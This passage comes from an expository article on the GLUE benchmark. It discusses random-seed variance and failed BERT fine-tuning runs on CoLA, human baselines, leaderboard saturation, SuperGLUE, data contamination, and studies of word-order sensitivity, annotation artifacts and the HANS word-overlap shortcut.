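The best of the 625 runs scored 67.6 on CoLA, while two earlier papers had reported 60.6 and 62.1 for the same model. RoBERTa, which had better pretraining, had a published score of 68.0. A team that tries many seeds and reports the best can therefore appear to have a better model than a team that tries a few. Some of the gain also comes from picking a run that happens to suit the development sentences. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that the expected score on separate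 test data starts to fall when researchers choose among too many runs, and it recommends five or ten.

### Failed runs

Much of the spread on CoLA comes from runs that fail completely, ending no more accurate than a majority-class classifier. If 3% of runs scored 0 and the rest scored 62, the standard deviation would be over ten points. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) reports a mean of 45.6 and a standard deviation of 25.6 over 25 CoLA runs with the usual settings, about what one would expect if a quarter of them failed. If so, the mean is misleading, because it is far from the scores of both the successful and the failed runs.

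Researchers had often blamed small training sets for failed runs. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by cutting CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each. Many more runs failed when training lasted the usual three passes through the data. But when the team trained for as many updates as on the full data, only one run failed, on CoLA, so the cause was too few updates rather than too few examples. In failed runs, the training signal to BERT's lower layers almost vanished early in training, so those layers hardly learned.

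Both teams traced part of the problem to a missing step in BERT's training code. Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, sets the size of each update from running averages that start at zero. Its designers included a correction for this, but BERT's creators left it out. With the usual settings, the tenth update is about 6.5 times as large as it should be, and the hundredth about three times. Three passes over CoLA in batches of 32 sentences take only about 800 updates, so the updates are too large throughout. The same training on SST-2 takes more than 6,000, and the error is negligible for most of them.

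Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The standard deviation on CoLA fell from 25.6 to 1.8 and the mean rose from 45.6 to 62.1. The best score rose only from 64.6 to 65.3, so the new method mainly prevented failed runs. Zhang and colleagues got a similar standard deviation, 1.5 points, with the correction and only three passes.

Failures still occur with newer methods. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compares techniques that train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. One of them, LoRA+, scored 61.8 on CoLA at one learning rate (the setting for the size of each update) and 0.0 at another. At the second rate, it also scored 50.9 on SST-2, the score that a program would get on the development set by always answering "positive".

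### Seed variation in 2025 and 2026

When no run fails, the differences between seeds are modest. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with five seeds and got a mean of 64.5 on CoLA with a standard deviation of 0.64. Any two runs gave different answers on about 60 of the 1,043 development sentences. Two equally good systems that disagreed this often would typically differ by nearly two points of MCC by chance, so the small spread is no evidence that some seeds produced models that were better at judging grammar.

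For SST-2, Zhou and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.71 points for accuracy but 0.36 for F1. The two should vary about equally because the classes are evenly divided, and 0.36 is closer to what Dodge's team found, so 0.71 may be a mistake.

Changing the fine-tuning seed can reverse the ranking of models with similar scores. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports three models' average scores over seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks for each of two fine-tuning seeds. Changing the seed moved the averages by 0.37 to 0.58 points, more than any gap between the models under the same seed. One model came first both times, but the other two changed places.

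A significance test on one pair of runs doesn't account for variation between training runs. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which is not about GLUE, adding 348 training examples changed a score by 0.010, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The effect disappeared when the team retrained with three new seeds. The interval had accounted only for the choice of test items.

Either sampling error or variation between training runs can be the larger source of chance differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested a text classifier on 1,065 items, nearly the same number as in CoLA's test set. The sampling error was 1.0 point, while the standard deviation between runs with different seeds was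 1.6 points when they used a fifth of the training data and 0.1 points when they used all of it.

Fixing the seed does not necessarily make a result repeatable. *AQLoRA* (2026) found as much variation among three runs with the same seed as among six with different seeds, because some computations on its hardware were not exactly repeatable. A few runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. In the same paper, one method looked significantly less stable than another with three runs each, but the difference disappeared with six.

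### What to report with a GLUE score

To show that one trained system beats another, a team needs a paired test on their answers. To show that a training method is better, it also needs several runs of both methods, with the same number of tuning attempts for each. For CoLA, a useful report would give the mean and standard deviation of MCC over at least five runs, how many runs failed, and whether the mean includes them. It would also state whether the scores come from the development or the test set, and how the team chose any run it submitted. Because the leaderboard limits submissions, most teams will have to measure the spread between runs on the development set and give an interval for the one test score.

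Publishing the predictions would let others run the paired tests, so Card and colleagues suggest that leaderboards release every system's predictions on the development set. The extra runs can take little compute if teams concentrate them on the small tasks. *PaPaformer* (2025), a paper on a small language model, averages results over five seeds on most GLUE tasks but uses two for MNLI and one for QQP, where training takes longest and scores vary least.

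## Human scores, saturation and what GLUE is used for now

When GLUE appeared in 2018, researchers had measured people on only some of its nine tasks, using different methods, so nobody knew how much room for improvement an average of 70 left. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman tested people on all nine tasks in the same way and published a human average of 87.1 in May 2019, which a system passed about two weeks later.

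### How Nangia and Bowman measured people

Nangia and Bowman hired workers through Hybrid, an online marketplace similar to Mechanical Turk. For each task, a worker read short instructions and practised on 20 examples from the development set. Workers who got less than 65% right could not continue. During practice, workers could look up the answers and then change their own, so the practice round checked effort more than skill.

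In the main round, five workers labeled each of 500 random test examples per task (145 for WNLI), for an average of $17 an hour. Their majority vote counted as the human answer. Nangia and Bowman also scored the examples on which all five workers agreed, and they tested BERT with less training data:

| | GLUE score | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 87.1 | 66.4 | 97.8 |
| BERT | 80.5 | 60.5 | 94.9 |
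| People, unanimous examples only | 93.7 | 83.6 | 100.0 |
| BERT, the same examples | 83.5 | 69.2 | 97.5 |
| BERT, at most 500 training examples per task | 68.5 | 37.2 | 88.1 |

The human CoLA score of 66.4 comes from crowdworkers. It is 4.9 points below the 71.3 scored by the five linguistics students who checked CoLA's labels. Nangia and Bowman attribute the gap to the students' expertise, but chance could also explain it. By the formula for the standard error of Matthews correlation, the 95% interval is about ±7 points for the 500 sentences the crowdworkers judged and ±11 for the students' 200.

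Nangia and Bowman call their human average conservative, mainly because the workers had so little training. On QQP, the Quora question task, people scored an F1 of 59.5 and BERT scored 72.1. BERT had learned from 364,000 labeled pairs, while the workers had 20 examples and instructions that Nangia and Bowman themselves found hard to reconcile with the labels. The human average is therefore lower partly because the workers did not know exactly how to label the examples in some tasks.

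### From 70.0 to 91.3

The table shows how the leading test scores rose. The 2019 figures come partly from copies of the leaderboard in *RoBERTa* (2019) and *ALBERT* (2019), the papers on two of BERT's successors. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues also give an average of 82.1 for their larger model, but this average excludes WNLI.

| Date | System | GLUE score | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
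| 2018 | Best of the GLUE team's first systems | 70.0 | 33.6 | 90.4 |
| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | 45.4 | 91.3 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | 60.5 | 94.9 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 | 65.4 | 95.6 |
| May 2019 | People | 87.1 | 66.4 | 97.8 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN, improved | 87.6 | 68.4 | 96.5 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | 67.8 | 96.8 |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 | 67.8 | 96.7 |
| 16 September 2019 | ALBERT | 89.4 | 69.1 | 97.1 |
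| October 2019 | T5 | 90.3 | 71.6 | 97.5 |
| 6 January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.8 | 71.5 | 97.5 |
| 1 January 2022 | Vega v1 | 91.3 | 73.8 | 97.9 |

MT-DNN passed the human score mainly by improving on one task. According to Microsoft, a new method for resolving pronouns raised its WNLI score from 65.1 to 89.0. That gain added 2.7 points to its average. Without it, MT-DNN would have averaged about 84.9, below the human score.

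CoLA contributed 4.5 points of the 21.3-point difference between the first and last rows, and SST-2 only 0.8. CoLA also benefited more from larger models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the T5 paper, reports that CoLA rose from 51.1 to 71.6 and SST-2 from 95.2 to 97.5 between T5-Base and the 11-billion-parameter version.

Many leading entries were ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. RoBERTa's entry used five to seven models per task. The human score also pools five people's answers, so the use of ensembles doesn't make the comparison unfair.

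Systems took much longer to pass people on SST-2. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes Vega v1 as the first system to exceed human performance on SST-2 and WNLI. Its lead on SST-2 was 0.1 points, or about two of the 1,821 test sentences. The human score comes from only 500 sentences, each worth 0.2 points, so the lead is too small to show that Vega v1 is better than people. The WNLI claim is doubtful too, because another entry in the paper's copy of the leaderboard scores 96.6, also above the human score of 95.9.

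By then the benchmark was saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the leading systems. The top score rose 20 points between GLUE's release and T5, but only one more point in the next two years. The nine leading systems that Zhong and colleagues list for January 2022 had averages between 90.3 and 91.3, and sampling error alone gives each average an interval of roughly ±0.7. ERNIE had the best CoLA score, 75.5, but came third overall.

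The last clearly recorded change at the top of the GLUE leaderboard came in October 2022, when Microsoft announced that T-ULRv6 had taken first place. Unlike most earlier leaders, T-ULRv6 was multilingual, and Microsoft emphasised that it could beat specialised English models on an English benchmark.

### What beating people on CoLA means

A CoLA score above 66.4 means a system matched the linguists' labels better than the majority vote of five crowdworkers did. The system is not necessarily a better judge of English, because non-linguists often disagree with linguists about these sentences.

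Even on the sentences where all five workers gave the same answer, their MCC against the linguist's labels was only 83.6 on GLUE's scale. If between 70% and 80% of those sentences are acceptable, and the workers accepted about that many, then all five contradicted the linguist on roughly 5 to 7% of them.

A fine-tuned system can do better than the workers on disputed sentences because it was trained on 8,551 of the linguists' labels. Half of CoLA's test sentences come from the same 17 publications as its training data, so a system may learn which odd meanings an author rejects or which constructions the author's dialect allows. The workers saw only 20 examples, too few to learn these habits.

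BERT's CoLA score depended heavily on the number of labelled training examples. It scored 37.2 with 500 examples, 49.0 with 1,000 and 57.6 with 5,000. Some of this improvement is legitimate, since any judge has to learn where linguists draw the line between an unacceptable sentence and a merely strange one. But GLUE's single CoLA score does not show how much of it comes from learning patterns specific to the publications its sentences came from.

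The best systems also passed the linguistics students' 71.3. To score higher than the students, a system must agree with the linguist more often than their majority judgment does. It might do so by catching errors the students missed or by learning the sources' conventions, but only the first would make it a better judge of English.

BERT trailed people by 5.9 points on all the CoLA sentences and by 14.4 on those that annotators judged unanimously. The larger gap exaggerates people's advantage because the unanimous set excludes the sentences they found hardest. But BERT's own score also rose on that set, from 60.5 to 69.2, so the excluded sentences seem to have been difficult or doubtful for BERT too.

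### Are the systems superhuman?

Humans had fallen to 23rd place on the GLUE leaderboard by the time *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that language systems had surpassed them. The paper contrasts these systems, which only have to beat a few crowdworkers with little training to count as superhuman, with chess programs such as IBM's Deep Blue, which had to beat the best player in the world, Garry Kasparov.

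Their detailed criticism concerns two other benchmarks, GLUE's successor SuperGLUE and the question-answering dataset SQuAD. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a small part of the test set, as little as 3% in one case, while systems answered all of it. Some of the human scores were also based on majority votes, while one was an average of individual scores. Known pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and poorly paid workers may have been less careful.

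Some of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is "true". A careful reader will get such an item wrong, though a system can get it right by picking up accidental patterns in the training data.

Some of these objections apply less to GLUE's human scores, because Nangia and Bowman used nearly the same procedure for every task and paid the crowdworkers reasonably well. Testing people on a random sample makes the human score less precise, but it does not favour people or models. The problem with the labels applies fully, especially to CoLA. It would be fairer to say that the leading systems predict GLUE's labels better than briefly trained crowdworkers do.

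### SuperGLUE and its short life

GLUE's creators and several colleagues responded in 2019 with a harder benchmark. *SuperGLUE* argues that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress because systems had passed the human average, even though the best systems scored only 0.42 on GLUE's diagnostic inference examples, using the three-class version of MCC, compared with 0.80 for people.

The team asked other researchers to suggest tasks and received about 30 proposals. They discarded those with unsuitable licences or formats and tested the rest on BERT and on people. They then removed tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without extensive training.

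SuperGLUE kept only two of GLUE's nine tasks, RTE and the Winograd puzzles, and reformatted the puzzles to mark the pronoun and a noun it might refer to. It dropped both single-sentence tasks, CoLA and SST-2, along with MRPC, STS-B, QQP, MNLI and QNLI. Its six new tasks include answering questions about a passage, choosing the more plausible cause of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

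SuperGLUE dropped CoLA, so its average no longer includes an MCC score, but it still uses MCC for the diagnostic examples it keeps from GLUE. It merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one class and scores the predictions with ordinary two-class MCC.

SuperGLUE also has stricter rules. Teams may submit only six times a month and may not use the unlabeled test examples during development. Their systems may not share information between test examples, which rules out the shortcut that many systems used on QNLI.

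Vega v1's method for CoLA on the original GLUE leaderboard would have broken that last rule. Zhong and colleagues first trained their model with extra sentences similar to CoLA's. They then had it label the CoLA test sentences, added these predicted labels to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process. The true labels stayed hidden, but the model could adapt to the test sentences. Its CoLA score of 73.8 was still lower than ERNIE's 75.5.

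The SuperGLUE team's best baseline scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people, and the team expected the gap to be hard to close. T5 reached 88.9 within months. In January 2021, Microsoft reported that DeBERTa had passed the human score, with 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for an ensemble. Vega v2, the subject of *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*, led with 91.3 in October 2022.

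A system passed the human average on SuperGLUE after about 20 months, only slightly longer than it took on GLUE. Choosing tasks that were difficult for BERT left room for improvement at first, but pretraining a larger model and fine-tuning it on labeled examples still raised scores, as it had on GLUE.

### GLUE in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use GLUE mainly to compare small models and training methods under the same conditions. A team can fine-tune a model on most of the tasks with little compute and compare its results with years of published ones.

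*Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), a paper on training algorithms, uses GLUE this way, with RoBERTa as the model. It calls GLUE "a rigorous testbed" and RoBERTa "state-of-the-art", though RoBERTa had not been state-of-the-art for years. That matters little for the experiment, which compares how well different algorithms train the same model.

Studies of efficient fine-tuning, such as the 2026 comparison of LoRA variants, use GLUE for much the same purpose. GLUE can also show how much accuracy a model loses when it is made smaller. *ALBERT*, an early example, cut a model from 108 million parameters to 31 million by sharing one set of weights among all the layers, and the model's SST-2 development score fell from 92.8 to 90.6.

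GLUE also remains useful for evaluating models trained on little text. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears, includes tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE in its evaluation.

Wizwand's *Natural Language Understanding on GLUE (Full Suite Reporting)*, a web page that collects published results, lists three systems from February 2026:

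| Model | CoLA | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA | 31.5 | 90.8 | 57.8 |
| Mamba | 31.1 | 88.6 | 54.4 |
| ProtoT | 27.7 | 90.0 | 5x.x |

In the last row, 5x.x means that only the first digit of the RTE score is certain, so the score is somewhere in the fifties.

These scores are close to those of the GLUE team's best system in 2018. They probably belong to small models that use the LLaMA and Mamba architectures, not to the well-known large models of those names. GLUE is far from saturated for such small models, but it may still not separate them. The 95% interval for a CoLA score in this range is about ±6 points, which is wider than any gap in the CoLA column.

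The CoLA figures must be MCC, because they are too low to be plausible accuracies. The 2026 comparison of LoRA variants also evidently uses MCC, since it reports a failed run as 0.0. Beauchemin and Khoury report both measures in their 2025 study of French, but they chose their training settings by accuracy, which could favour versions of a model that label too many sentences acceptable.

GLUE is less useful for larger models. RoBERTa classifies about 96.4% of the SST-2 development sentences correctly, which leaves only 31 mistakes. The difference in score between two good ways of fine-tuning it may be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method.

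### Prompted models and leaked test data

Most people now give language models instructions instead of fine-tuning them. On CoLA, this has produced surprisingly low scores. Beauchemin and Khoury gave eight large language models acceptability tasks in eight languages, including CoLA for English, with no training examples. On average, the models did worse than a program that always answers "acceptable".

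This comparison presumably refers to accuracy, by which even a model with some knowledge of grammar can lose to the constant answer.

GPT-4o and the two other models that rechecked CoLA's labels did better. Their majority vote matched 75% of the labels. If the vote accepted as many sentences as the linguists did, its MCC would be about 0.40, well below BERT's 0.605 in 2018. Newer models are much more capable than these three, so this result is weak evidence of what prompting can achieve now.

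BERT was trained on thousands of CoLA's labels, while a prompted model has to infer what the linguists meant by "acceptable", so BERT's higher score doesn't show that it had better knowledge of English. Even a model that judged sentences exactly as a careful native speaker does might score only about 70, as the students did.

SST-2 is easier to explain in a prompt, since "positive" and "negative" mean roughly what they do in everyday speech. A prompted model still has to label mild or mixed sentences as one or the other, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn from the labels how the original raters tended to judge them.

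High scores on SST-2 are also hard to interpret because a model may have seen the answers during training, a problem known as data contamination. The treebank's labels had been public for five years when GLUE appeared, and developers now train language models on huge collections of text from the web. A model that has memorized a labeled sentence can answer correctly without judging its sentiment.

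Keeping CoLA's test labels private gives only limited protection, because the sentences come from published books and articles that mark the unacceptable ones with an asterisk. A model trained on Ross's dissertation may therefore have encountered the answers in their original form. CoLA rewords some examples, but most would still be recognisable.

Unlabeled text can help too. BERT learned from Wikipedia, which is also the source of QNLI's sentences. When Nangia and Bowman cut BERT's labeled training data to 500 examples per task, its QNLI score fell by only 7 points, from 92.7 to 85.7, while its MNLI score fell by about 25. They suggest that the shared source partly explains the smaller drop on QNLI.

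The low CoLA scores of prompted models are some evidence that those models were not simply repeating memorized labels. A high score would be more ambiguous. The surest check for memorization would be to test the same model on sentences that people wrote and labeled after its training ended.

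## What a high GLUE score shows about language understanding

Treating a high GLUE score as evidence that a system understands English assumes that the tasks require understanding, that the best systems solve them by understanding, and that the average over nine tasks measures a general ability. Understanding here means working out a sentence's meaning from its words and their order. Several of the best-known experiments therefore test whether changing the order lowers the score.

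### Shuffling the words of test sentences

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on GLUE tasks, then shuffled the words of one sentence in each test example. They used only development examples that a model had classified correctly before shuffling, with equal numbers from each class, so accuracy started at 100% and would fall to about 50% if the model lost all useful information.

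The table shows how often the models still gave the original label, averaged over the three models:

| Task | Words shuffled | Groups of three words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLA | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

Shuffling the words in a sentence has very different effects on GLUE's two single-sentence tasks. The CoLA models labeled almost every shuffled sentence unacceptable, which is correct because shuffling turns a good sentence into a bad one. Their answers therefore matched the original labels only for the half of the sentences that were already unacceptable. The SST-2 models kept 84% of their answers after shuffling. One of them labeled "the film 's performances are thrilling" positive and gave the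 same label to three shuffled versions with full confidence.

Pham and colleagues argue that a system that truly understood language would reject a shuffled sentence or, if the task didn't allow that, do no better than chance. This standard is too strict for SST-2, which has no label for nonsense. A person who saw "thrilling", "film" and "performances" in a jumble would also guess that the review was favourable. The models' correct guesses on shuffled reviews are better evidence that SST-2 seldom requires understanding than that the models lack it. The QQP results are stronger evidence against the models, because they could have answered "not duplicate" but often labeled a real question and its own scrambled version as duplicates.

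CoLA's result is also less impressive than it looks, because a random shuffle is a much cruder fault than the one in "Maryann should leaving". A model can recognise a jumble without knowing which sentences linguists judge acceptable. The 71.8% after a noun swap is hard to interpret, because many sentences are still acceptable with two nouns exchanged.

To find out what the SST-2 models relied on, the team used LIME, which deletes words at random and records how a model's confidence changes. They applied it to the examples for which RoBERTa classified all five shuffled versions correctly, about 65% of the development set. In 57% of these, the most influential word appeared in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When that word was positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it was negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time.

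Pham and colleagues conclude that a single word can predict the label of at least 60% of the SST-2 development set. Their dictionary results directly support only about 36% (0.65 × 0.57 × 0.97), and reaching 60% requires assuming that words missing from the dictionary are just as informative. LIME also selects each word by its effect on a prediction already known to be correct, which makes agreement with the label more likely.

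The evidence on QNLI is stronger because the researchers disabled parts of the model and measured the effect. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, components that compute how strongly each word's representation is influenced by the other words. In 15 of them, the largest weights linked similar words in the question and the answer sentence, such as "manage" and "managed". Disabling those 15 cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. The GLUE team had chosen QNLI's pairs so that counting shared words would not be enough, but matching similar words evidently still helped a great deal.

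Greater sensitivity to word order also does little to raise GLUE scores. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to spot sentences in which they had swapped two words, then fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks. On a scale where 0 means that shuffling has no effect and 1 means that it reduces accuracy to chance, the model's sensitivity on SST-2 rose from 0.31 to 0.46. Its accuracy on unshuffled SST-2 sentences fell from 94.5% to 94.2%. The largest average gain was one point on RTE, or about three of the 277 development examples.

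### Pretraining on shuffled text

The models in those tests had learned from ordinary text, and word order was removed only at the end. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead pretrained RoBERTa on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia in which they had shuffled every sentence so that no word kept its place. They then fine-tuned and tested the model on normal sentences.

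For comparison, they trained a version on normal text without position embeddings, the part of the model that records where each word stands, so it could not use word order at any stage. Another version had no pretraining. The scores are averages on the development sets:

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled text | No position information | No pretraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
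| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| MNLI, matched | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 53.0 |
| CoLA (MCC × 100) | 52.5 | 31.1 | 2.4 | 8.1 |

Shuffling the words in the pretraining text lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on the tasks that Sinha and colleagues scored by accuracy. They infer that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a model which words tend to occur together, and that the model can learn whatever it needs to know about word order during fine-tuning.

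CoLA is again the exception. A model with no position information scores 83.2 on SST-2, equivalent to about 66 on the MCC scale, but only 2.4 on CoLA. The effect of shuffling on CoLA is harder to estimate because the normal model's scores have a standard deviation of 21 points, which suggests that some runs failed outright. If so, its successful runs scored well above its mean of 52.5, and shuffling lowered the score by more than the 21 points between the normal and shuffled models' means. Much of the word-order information CoLA requires may be very local, since a version that kept some pairs of neighbouring words together scored 50.8.

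The team also tested the models' grammar directly, before fine-tuning. In one test, a model had to choose the singular or plural form of a verb to match its subject, with another noun in between. The normal model chose correctly 91.2% of the time and the shuffled one 59.0%, where guessing would get 50%. So the shuffled model began fine-tuning with very little command of this basic English grammar, yet it scored only a few points lower on most GLUE tasks.

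Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues objected in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) that the shuffled text kept some traces of word order. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and Sinha's team had shuffled whole words before the split, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. Shuffling a short sentence also often leaves words next to their original neighbours. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the shuffled model's internal representations, and it correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 65–72% of the time. Its accuracy was 80–82% with the normal model and about 50% with the model that had no position information.

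They also showed that GLUE's insensitivity is not typical of all language tests. On six harder tasks, the shuffled model trailed the normal one by an average of 8.1 points:

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled text |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news summary) | 73.5 | 61.1 |
| Winograd puzzles in SuperGLUE's format | 73.5 | 62.9 |
| WinoGrande (a larger set of such puzzles) | 62.9 | 55.7 |
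| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 77.6 | 72.4 |

ReCoRD and WinoGrande, two of the tasks with the largest gaps, were filtered to remove examples that a system could solve from word statistics alone. A test can therefore be designed to depend on word order, but most GLUE tasks don't depend on it much.

In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) trained small BERT models on Wikipedia text with the letters of each longer word put in alphabetical order, so that "because" became "abceesu". The average score over eight GLUE tasks fell only from 71.2 to 69.4, but the CoLA score fell from 19.5 to 7.2. The average over the other seven tasks fell by just 0.4 points.

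BERT handles many common words as single units, so it treats "abceesu" as a new name for "because", and the experiment shows little about how well models read misspelled text. The drop on CoLA might come from losing endings such as "-ing" and "-ed", whose letters sorting mixes into the rest of the word. Both CoLA scores are very low, though, which Sperduti and Moreo attribute to limited training.

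### Clues in the hypotheses

MNLI has a different weakness, which comes from how its creators collected it. Paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers often added "no" or "never" to contradict the premise, and often added a reason or a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much these habits reveal about the labels. They trained a simple text classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It labeled 53.9% of MNLI's matched test examples correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both, so any accuracy above 35.4% comes from clues unrelated to inference.

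They then divided the test set into "easy" examples, which this classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three of the best systems of the time did much better on the easy part:

| System | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the systems rely heavily on the clues, but the table supports that only in part. On the hard examples, the clues point to the wrong answer. DIIN still got 64.1% of them right, almost twice the rate of random guessing, so it must have been comparing the two sentences as well. Some easy examples are also easy for reasons other than the clues, so a system that ignored the clues might do better on them too.

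Removing the easy examples from the training data would not solve the problem. If every contradiction containing the word "no" were removed, the word would become a clue to the other two labels, entailment and neutral. Having language models write the hypotheses does not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested three such datasets, and classifiers that saw only the hypothesis still did far better than always guessing the most common label. A classifier trained on one model's data also worked well on the others', so the models' hypotheses seem to share similar patterns.

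### The HANS test of word overlap

A system can also take a shortcut that uses both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support this rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise, so a system can handle those with a second shortcut, based on negation.

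McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half the pairs. For example, "The judge thanked the actor" does not entail "The actor thanked the judge", though the two sentences have the same words. Some templates test narrower kinds of overlap, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause within it.

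"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested BERT and three older systems, all trained on MNLI, on a test set called HANS. BERT had an accuracy of 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four systems almost always answered "entailment". They were nearly perfect where that answer was right and mostly below 10% where it was wrong. Among the cases where it was wrong, BERT did best on sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced". In 49% of these, it correctly answered that the sentence doesn't entail that the doctor resigned. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, BERT got 0%.

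HANS is harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the overlap rule does not explain their mistakes.

The failure came largely from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's 393,000, BERT did very well on HANS. Its MNLI score barely moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so MNLI accuracy doesn't show whether a system follows the overlap rule. Some of the improvement was narrow. When the team left certain templates out of the added data, BERT handled some of them well but scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis, probably because none of the passives in the added data entailed theirs.

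Random variation between training runs supports the same point. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts automatically, reports that ordinary BERT models averaged 84.6% on MNLI, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On the HANS examples where simple word overlap misleads, they averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Runs with nearly identical MNLI scores can thus differ considerably in how they handle these sentences. The paper's best method for discouraging shortcuts raised the 9.5% to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point. Despite this large gain, the HANS result is still close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied by 19 points between runs.

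### Altered and unfamiliar inputs

HANS covers one kind of shortcut in one kind of task, and two later collections test GLUE systems more broadly. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), or AdvGLUE, applied 14 methods of altering text, such as misspelling a word or replacing it with a near-synonym, to five GLUE tasks, including SST-2 but not CoLA. Every system in the study scored far lower on the altered examples than on the originals.

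"Adversarial GLUE" also reports that when people checked the altered text, about 90% of what the automatic methods produced either changed the meaning or misled the human readers too. Earlier studies that skipped this check may have counted reasonable answers as errors. The AdvGLUE examples were selected because models like BERT and RoBERTa answered them wrongly, so they show that such failures exist, but not how often a user would encounter them.

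*GLUE-X* (2022) trains systems on GLUE tasks and tests them on unaltered text from 15 other datasets that require the same kinds of judgement, such as product reviews instead of film reviews. All 21 models did worse on the unfamiliar data. Part of such a drop can come from differences in labelling, since two teams may use different criteria to decide whether a review is positive or negative.

Newer models have done better on tests of this sort without solving them. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT beat earlier systems on most of the altered and out-of-domain classification tasks tested, but still made many mistakes. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that reordering the input lowered GPT-4o's F1 on MRPC by 2.78% when the prompt contained no examples, and hardly affected the smaller GPT-4o mini. That is a modest effect on a small dataset, and GPT-4o was an old model by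 late 2026.

### GLUE's own diagnostic set

Wang and colleagues expected some of these problems and built the diagnostic set to show which aspects of language a system handles badly. Its 1,100 inference examples don't count toward the average. They started from real sentences in news, Wikipedia, academic papers and Reddit posts. They edited each sentence slightly to make a pair, then labeled the pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse pair is neutral.

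Word overlap is little help in predicting the label because the two sentences in each pair are so similar. When the team repeated the hypothesis-only test on the set, a classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses got 36.4% right, close to chance.

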